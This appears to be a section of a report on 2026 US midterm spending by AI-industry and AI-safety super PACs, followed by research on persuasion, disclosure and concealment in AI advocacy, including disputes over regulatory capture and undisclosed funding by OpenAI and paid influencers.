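| $43.3 million | AI-focused super PACs | Congressional races, to about 22 June | KIOS |
| Over $50 million | All AI-related super PACs | To about 26 June | Rogelberg |
| Over $28 million | Leading the Future's affiliates | Congressional candidates, to early September | Sludge |
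| $50.7 million | Both large networks | Primaries only | HR NEWS |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | Whole campaign | NDTV Profit |
| Over $63 million | Public First | Whole campaign, by its own count | NDTV Profit |

The last two rows total about $117 million. But by 26 October the Intercept had found only about $59 million in direct spending on candidates, including $7.4 million by Leading the Future and $1.1 million by Public First in the general election. Some of the difference is late spending, and some went to state races or other committees, such as the $3 million Public First gave to a committee supporting Scott Wiener. The rest probably includes issue advertisements, staff and other running costs.

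This gap is larger for Public First. Leading the Future spent about $27.4 million on primaries, which leaves roughly $23 million of the $50.7 million for Public First. Public First's own total is more than twice its direct spending up to late October.

Adding up the filings can also count the same money twice. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's main committee transferred $20 million to its affiliates Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter. That money appears once when the main committee sends it and again when an affiliate buys advertising. Most of these totals also exclude Meta, which had announced $65 million for super PACs involved in state elections.

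### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future named its first target as Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. The act requires AI companies to publish information on their safeguards and report safety incidents. In October 2025 Bores entered the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. In an early advertisement, the group attacked laws like his for creating a "chaotic patchwork", so it did argue about AI in this race.

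It spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit, although a tally of federal filings gives $13.2 million. Rogelberg's total of $19 million includes other super PACs that favour AI safety. Adding the $8 million spent against him gives the $27 million "proxy war" in the headline.

On 23 June Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. With 85% of votes counted, Lasher had 39.1%, Bores 35% and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, 11%. Lasher was the favourite, had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and benefited from $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. These advantages weaken any claim by Leading the Future that it beat the author of an AI law. AI groups spent about twice as much to help Bores as to hurt him, and the two sides spent similar amounts if Bloomberg's money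 is included.

The attack may even have helped him. KIOS reported before the vote that the many advertisements, mailings and texts seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field. Nobody can know how he would have done if neither network had spent money, and the four-point margin was small enough that either side's spending could have mattered.

Other legislators might conclude from the race that sponsoring an AI law attracts $8 million in attacks, or that it attracts even more in support. Lasher avoided the attack even though he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores and told both companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them. This suggests that this kind of threat may deter politicians from leading on AI more than from voting for regulation.

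Leading the Future's victory also cost it donations. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Conway had similarly broken with Fairshake in 2024, when he accused its backers of "selfish hidden agendas", according to The New Republic's *The Crypto Bros Are Taking Over Politics*.

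### South Carolina and the win rates

Leading the Future's most embarrassing defeat came in November in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The Republican senator Darline Graham won 46.5% of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, together spent $4.8 million on Graham. Lower spending figures come from earlier counts or cover American Mission alone.

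Andrews had promised more protection for children online and phone-free schools. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Carson said Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". But most of the money arrived in the final weeks because the seat was already in danger, so the defeat doesn't show that AI money hurt Graham. The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives' Biggest Night in a Generation* reports that Democrats also gained Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which Trump had likewise won by double digits.

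When NDTV Profit reported the results, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates had won and two races were uncalled. One of those was in Mississippi, where the group had backed the Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith. AP later declared the Democrat Scott Colom the winner, with a lead of 4,669 votes. Leading the Future's final record is therefore 41 or 42 wins out of 48, depending on the other uncalled race. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won.

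These records are very weak evidence of whose money worked better. A group whose spending had no effect would still expect to win 42 of 48 races if it backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had an even chance. If another group's spending also had no effect, but it backed five of these safe candidates and 12 in even contests, it would expect to win about 11 of 17. The odds are invented, but the win totals they produce are close to both networks' results.

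Leading the Future backed many safe candidates. In May it announced support for Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, all of whom had Trump's endorsement, according to Fox News (2026). By July, 25 of its 28 candidates had won their primaries and two had yet to face voters, according to a CNBC article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Public First had won ten of 11 races by then. Leading the Future's lower win rate in November partly reflects Republicans who won primaries in the spring and then faced a Democratic wave.

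A win rate also gives every race equal weight. American Mission spent $877,000 supporting Flint in Montana's June primary, and he beat Al Olszewski by 30 points. Trump had endorsed Flint, and advertising on that scale is unlikely to explain so large a margin. Flint lost the general election in November, so a scorecard can count him as both a win and a loss. Neither result measures how many votes the spending changed. A better test would compare the group's candidates with similar candidates it spent nothing on.

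### Did AI decide votes?

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres and AI a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress, though the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not their most important issue.

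Polls that ranked issues against each other put AI much lower. Earlier in the year, Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. People can sincerely call data centres crucial without changing how they vote.

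The strongest evidence that AI changed votes comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Among opponents of local data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents remained more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't show that data centres caused the difference, because Trump had loudly defended them, and voters who were losing patience with him for other reasons may have turned against the centres too.

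The size of the national swing also suggests a broader cause. According to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*, almost every demographic group moved towards the Democrats compared with 2024, with voters under 30 shifting by 32 points. In Mississippi, The Korea Times' *Mississippi elects Democrat Scott Colom as state's first Black US senator* (2026) attributes Hyde-Smith's defeat to the state's large Black population, discontent with the economy and her own mistakes, such as suggesting that people who found beef expensive could choose other proteins. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

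Local ballot measures give clearer evidence of voters' views on data centres, because people could judge the issue separately from candidates. Restrictions passed in 40 of 41 contests by one count, though other trackers give different totals. AI probably helped Democrats a little, mostly through data centres, but the evidence doesn't show that it decided control of Congress. Politicians may still behave as if it did. Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had promoted his state as a centre of AI, announced a halt to new data centre permits but still lost. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's money.

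### What donors get after the election

Even if campaign donations change few votes, they may get donors a hearing. In a 2016 experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given money to campaigns. The request described the members, at random, as either local constituents or local donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the request mentioned donations.

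The experiment measured meetings rather than votes, and it studied campaign donors, whereas super PACs may not give to campaigns. But a representative who benefits from $1 million of supportive advertisements knows who paid for them and has a reason to take that person's call. Michael Beckel of Issue One, which seeks to reduce the influence of money in politics, told KIOS that such spending helps shape "who is at the table" when Congress writes laws.

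Politicians who receive campaign support can still take positions their donors oppose when those positions are popular. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. The group also supported Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, although the donors didn't necessarily lose by that bill because it includes limited preemption.

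Light-touch advocates need less from their allies in Congress than safety advocates do, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation still needs 60 votes in the Senate. With 44 seats, Republicans can block a bill that every Democrat supports even if three of their own members vote for it.

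## Appearing manipulative

A voter who enjoys a video about AI may feel differently after learning that a campaign group paid for it. The facts in the video are the same, but the voter now has a reason to wonder what the group left out. All the camps in the AI debate face accusations of manipulation, some for lies or secret payments and others just for choosing a good argument.

### How people recognise and resist persuasion

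In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the *persuasion knowledge model*. They argued that people learn from childhood how others try to influence them, and use this knowledge, along with what they know about the subject and the speaker, when someone tries to persuade them. Someone who recognises a tactic may reinterpret everything the speaker has said, which Friestad and Wright called a "change of meaning". For example, a shopper who enjoyed a salesperson's compliment may come to see it as a sales technique.

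In experiments that Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani published in 2000, people thought a shop assistant who praised a customer's appearance was less sincere if the praise came before the purchase than if it came afterwards, when it could no longer affect the sale. Distracted people were less likely to suspect a motive unless it was obvious. Likewise, a voter half-watching an advertisement may be less likely to ask who made it than a congressional aide who meets lobbyists all day.

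People sometimes accept persuasion even when they recognise it. A patient knows that a doctor is trying to persuade them to stop smoking, and may be grateful. Suspicion does more damage when the listener thinks the speaker has an *ulterior motive*, a reason for speaking that the speaker would rather not mention.

People can also resist a speaker whose motives they trust. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm described the urge to resist pressure, which he called *reactance*. People who feel that someone is taking away their freedom to choose want to restore it, sometimes by doing the opposite of what they are asked. A phrase such as "you have no choice but to support this bill" could therefore put off people who would otherwise have agreed.

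Reminding people that they are free to refuse a request can make them more likely to agree to it. In a French experiment published in 2000, Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual had someone ask strangers for bus money. 10% gave some, compared with 47.5% when the request ended by saying that they were free to accept or refuse. With about 40 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 18 percentage points. Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies found a much smaller average effect, a correlation of 0.13, which was weaker still when people didn't have to decide immediately, as with most political requests.

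Reactance also seems less of a danger in campaign advertising than the theory suggests. The "pushier" advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues studied did no worse than gentler ones, and in 2020 they improved candidates' favourability more.

### What disclosure does

Disclosure should help people judge a speaker's motives, but many don't notice it. In 2016 Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people an advertisement designed to look like a news article. Every version carried some kind of label, but only 17 people recognised it as advertising.

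When people learn who paid for a message, it can become less persuasive. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found in a 2015 experiment that an attack advertisement worked better when it came from an unknown group than when it came from a rival candidate. This advantage disappeared when people learned who the group's donors were. A super PAC with a bland name therefore has a reason to hide its donors, although its filings eventually name most of them.

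Disclosure can also make a speaker less careful. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about this incentive and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew allowed for some of the exaggeration but not enough, so their guesses were the highest. Perhaps advisers felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the listener had been warned. An executive who says "of course, I have a stake in this" may also feel freer to overstate the case.

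Telling people that AI wrote a message is another kind of disclosure, and in the experiment on AI-written policy messages it did not make them less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* measured Americans' support for a policy on a 0 to 100 scale before and after they read a message written by GPT-4o. The four policies concerned geoengineering, imported medicines, college athletes' pay and the liability of social media companies. The researchers chose topics on which few people had firm views, to give the labels the best chance of making a difference.

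Of the readers told that an expert AI model wrote the message, 94.6% believed the label, as did 89.3% of those told that a human expert wrote it. Of the readers who saw no label, 39% thought a person wrote the message and 31% thought AI did.

| Comparison | Difference in how far readers moved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to 0.80 |
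| AI label against no label | +0.11 points | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label, leaving out people who disbelieved their label | −1.82 points | −3.74 to 0.10 |

The AI label also made no significant difference to how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they would share it. The label may have made the message slightly less persuasive, particularly in the last comparison, but a loss of more than about two points compared with an unlabelled message is unlikely. Older participants reacted less well to the AI label than to the human one. The experiment had no group that read nothing, which makes it harder to judge how persuasive the messages were but matters less for comparing labels.

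A campaign that drafts its leaflets with AI therefore has little to lose by admitting it, at least on subjects like these. The result is less encouraging for legislators, because under a labelling law people would know more about what they read but wouldn't be much harder to persuade. However, readers couldn't learn from the label whether anyone stood to gain from persuading them. An AI company's name under an argument against AI regulation would reveal such an interest, and the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to it.

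### Four kinds of concealment

Critics might call a campaigner manipulative if she worries most about human extinction but speaks only about jobs at a union meeting. Her speech alone isn't enough to show whether they are right.

She may only have *selected a true argument for its appeal*. She believes that some members will lose their jobs to AI, and she chose to talk about jobs because people generally find them a more compelling subject than extinction. Her website explains her other fears, and she describes them to anyone who asks. All advocates leave out most of what they think, because nobody would listen to all of it. The members can still judge her argument about jobs on its merits.

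An advocate who mainly fears extinction from AI but talks to a union about jobs is hiding her main concern if she avoids a direct question about her other fears, or deletes her old posts about extinction before the meeting. Everything she says about jobs may still be true, but the members will misjudge what she will do later. If Congress offered mandatory safety tests in return for dropping help for displaced workers, she would probably accept, and the union would lose an ally it had counted on.

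*Hiding who pays* can mislead people even when the campaigner is sincere. A foundation worried about extinction might fund her campaign under a name that suggests workers started it. Even if she cared about jobs more than anything else, members would then overestimate how many workers supported the campaign and how free she was to disagree with her donor.

She would be *saying what she does not believe* if she told members that half their jobs would vanish within two years while privately expecting AI to create as many jobs as it destroyed, or if she told them she thought the risk of extinction was nonsense. Either statement would be a lie, even if the law she wanted might save the members' lives.

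The same distinctions apply to an investor who opposes AI rules mainly to protect his shares but talks only about new medicines. If he expects AI to produce those medicines and discloses his investments, he has chosen an appealing argument. But he is hiding something if he gets a patients' group to make the argument without telling it who is paying.

The hardest distinction to make is between choosing an argument that suits the audience and hiding a main concern. A useful test is whether the plan would still work if the audience knew about it. For example, a campaigner seeking a union's support could say, "I worry most about losing control of AI, but we both want protection for your members." She has little reason to hide her main concern if the union would still work with her, but if the alliance depends on the members not finding out, she is using them. She needn't mention extinction in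 every speech, but she should bring it up before asking the union for money or a public endorsement.

Nobody appears to have measured how much each kind of concealment reduces trust. Researchers could give all participants the same speech about jobs and randomly vary whether they learn of the speaker's main fear beforehand, afterwards from a hostile journalist, or not at all. If early disclosure had little effect on trust and late discovery greatly reduced it, campaigners would have a selfish reason to be open as well as a moral one.

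### The dispute over plain speaking

Safety advocates disagree about how strategically to choose their words. On X, Rob Bensinger, a longtime employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticised effective altruists for treating communication as a game. He said people around Anthropic and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had encouraged others to play down their fears in order to look respectable and gain influence to use later.

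Bensinger argued that society relies on people either saying what they think or having aims that others can easily understand, such as making money or winning an election. When experts shade the truth for complicated strategic reasons, outsiders can't tell what the experts know. He also thought these strategists had a poor record of guessing what the public would accept. In his view, an expert who won't give a fairly full opinion should leave the conversation.

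The blogger Scott Alexander replied that the accusation was mostly false. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, had publicly put the chance of disaster at 50%, and Dario Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going very badly. Both had also said they would like more time. Alexander thought they sounded less alarmed than Bensinger because they were less alarmed, not because they were hiding anything.

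Alexander also argued that blunt warnings can do harm, and blamed MIRI for helping to get Sam Altman and Elon Musk interested in AI. Some readers had told him they took the danger seriously only after finding a calmer account than MIRI's. He wanted safety advocates to try several approaches at once without undermining one another.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that Bensinger had conflated people with quite different views. Bensinger later apologised for this and for sounding harsher than he had intended, and Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a deliberate strategy of undermining effective altruists.

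Much of this dispute is about whether mild wording is evidence that someone is hiding their real views. Mild wording isn't enough on its own, because a person who thinks the risk is 5% should sound calmer than one who thinks it is 95%. A difference between what someone tells colleagues and what they tell the public would be better evidence. Bensinger's argument is stronger as advice than as an accusation, since a habit of careful phrasing makes even sincere moderates hard to believe.

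A similar disagreement concerns how to speak about other people. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that advocates can do harm without lying when they dwell on hatred between powerful people. If each side expects the other to destroy it, both are less likely to seek an agreement. The essay's example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning to Pete Hegseth, who runs the US Department of War, that AI company leaders would discard him "like used toilet paper". It recommends that advocates consider how often and where they say such things, even when they believe them.

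Some commenters replied that this would distort discussion of important facts. For example, officials plan for AI companies to cooperate, so they need to know if the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic can't stand each other. Another argued that advocates won't seem very frightened of a deadly technology if they won't call the people building it enemies. But one commenter thought that calling AI researchers evil drives away the people whose minds most need changing. Advocates can avoid much of this problem by describing what a company is doing and why it is dangerous, without guessing at its leaders' characters.

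A video maker seeking donations on Manifund promised to explain the risk of extinction plainly and to acknowledge worries about jobs and misinformation, but not to exaggerate AI's water use "for rhetorical effect". This approach is still strategic, since the creator thinks plain speaking works, but it rules out repeating popular claims that the creator doesn't believe.

### Why seeking influence provokes distrust

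Even honest advocates can look manipulative if they are gathering power. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and gives jobs and grants preferentially to people who share its worries. Ngo accepted that nobody can achieve much without some power, but thought safety advocates sought it more than most campaigners do, partly because they felt great urgency and focused on elites.

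Outsiders can't easily check anyone's motives, so they look at who would gain power from a proposal. Ngo thought this was a sensible defence in a world where people often invent noble reasons for grabbing power. He listed reactions that safety advocates had already provoked, including hostility to billionaire philanthropy, journalism with a conspiratorial slant, and a movement for open-source AI. AI companies seek power too, but Ngo thought the public already expected that of them.

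He recommended informing the public and creating ways to stop anyone from gaining too much control over AI. He also thought officials' competence mattered more than whether they already feared AI, because competent people would respond as the danger became clearer. Above all, he warned people against believing that it is their job to ensure that everything goes well. People who believe this try to control others, provoke resistance, become more worried and then seek even more control.

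Ngo's account fits the persuasion knowledge model, in which people judge a speaker by what they think the speaker wants. But he gave examples and did not measure how much distrust power-seeking causes. Open-source developers, for instance, had commercial and ideological reasons to resist restrictions anyway. A later reader scored the essay zero for a different reason, arguing that any issue that becomes prominent in American politics tends to divide the parties, however modestly its advocates behave. If that is right, Ngo's advice might reduce suspicion among experts and officials without preventing a partisan fight.

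### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks responded on 14 October by accusing Anthropic of using fear to achieve *regulatory capture*, in which an industry, or one company in it, bends regulation to its own advantage. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

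Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive gave a longer answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

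The exemption is good evidence against the claim that this law hurts start-ups. Anthropic's biggest rivals can afford to publish safety plans, so the law gives Anthropic little advantage over them either. Sacks's claim about the states is also hard to defend. Many state AI laws cover subjects that have little to do with Anthropic, such as children's safety, and the company's letter helped weaken SB 1047, California's earlier bill.

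Other rules could favour large companies more. Sacks repeated his accusation in August 2026, warning that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", with models waiting in long queues for approval as drivers do at American licensing offices. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that the effect depends on what a regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down leading companies while helping smaller ones. Kahn thinks Sacks presents a false choice. San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them, although big chains probably find it easier to comply.

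Neither argument settles whether Anthropic is sincere. Amodei's statement mentions revenue that Anthropic gave up by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control, but that is better evidence of its worries over China than of its fear of losing control of AI. People could also question the sincerity of Sacks, a venture capitalist whose industry has a financial interest in light regulation.

The accusation may have damaged Anthropic whether or not it was fair. Semafor later described Amodei as visiting Washington to repair relationships and putting more emphasis on American leadership. Amodei has since told critics that warnings from company heads are not the main cause of the public's poor opinion of AI. According to Kahn, he blames "a crisis of trust" and thinks the fairest criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

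### Philanthropic money

More broadly, Sacks has blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a billion-dollar network funded by billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz, according to Fortune (2025). Donors have paid for much of the work on AI risk, but that doesn't show they created the public's distrust, some of which comes from worries about electricity bills and water.

More specific criticism concerns the people donors pay. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The grants were public, but legislators advised by the fellows might not have known about them. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has also received Open Philanthropy money, places reporters in newsrooms and publishes Transformer. Tarbell says donors have no influence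 over what its journalists write.

A donor that funds experts or reporters can choose people who already share its concerns, so it rarely needs anyone to say what they don't believe. Each of them may be honest, but together they can make a view look more common in their profession than it otherwise would. Naming the donor beside the work helps people allow for this. It also helps if the donor funds some people who disagree with it.

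Safety groups now pay video creators as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that ControlAI's own YouTube videos had received just over 8,000 views in total during 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator in 2025 received 1.6 million views, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the popular science series SciShow received 1.8 million. View counts don't measure how many people changed their minds, but the larger audiences explain why the group pays creators. Sponsorship is not deceptive if viewers can easily see who the sponsor is.

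Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a training course for creators, through which one organiser hoped to build connections with people who later became famous. "If we ever need to call on them," the organiser said, "then we can." This is a clear example of what Ngo meant by structural power-seeking. The remark doesn't suggest that the creators would be dishonest, but a viewer who read it might wonder whether a favourite presenter was returning a favour.

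### Company money and paid influencers

In January 2026 OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) announced that they were backing a California ballot measure on children and AI. They had merged two competing proposals into one that would require companies to estimate users' ages and prevent chatbots from making children emotionally dependent. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* notes that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill in the previous legislative session.

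Some of the later campaigning was less open. The San Francisco Standard reported that a group called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety organisations for support without telling them that OpenAI was funding it. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* quotes the head of one non-profit, who said the discovery left "a very grimy feeling". According to Futurism's *Open Secrets*, lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had promised $10 million to advance the proposal.

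This was a case of hiding who pays. An organisation deciding whether to endorse the campaign had an obvious interest in knowing that OpenAI, which would be subject to the rules, was paying for it. That holds even though OpenAI had already announced its support for the policy and its staff may sincerely want children to be safer. In March, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and other groups had asked OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, arguing that it was too narrow and would limit families' ability to sue. An organisation that knew about the funding could have looked for such clauses before giving its endorsement.

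Influencers have also been accused of taking money to support the AI industry without disclosing it. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* claimed that more than 80 people had "likely" been paid to share articles, some of which defended chip sales or attacked "doomers". Model Republic's publisher, the Midas Project, campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future. The other payments are mostly inferred, and Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* says there is no conclusive link to Nvidia.

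Secret political sponsorship also happens outside the AI debate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that some political campaigns pay little-known creators to publish hundreds of almost identical posts, hoping one will spread. TikTok bans paid political content, but the ban doesn't appear to stop it. In NewsGuard's sting operation *Pay to Say* (2026), 35% of TikTok influencers agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing the payment. Viewers who learn how common this is may start to doubt unpaid creators too.

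OpenAI has itself accused opponents of hiding their donors. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary told reporters that advocacy groups opposing the company "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked who funds them, and that their backers might own shares in OpenAI's competitors. The groups deny ties to Musk or Meta. OpenAI suspected Musk partly because the chair of one group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The Decoder reports that the company's owners, an elderly couple, had named it after the street, formerly called Tesla Street.
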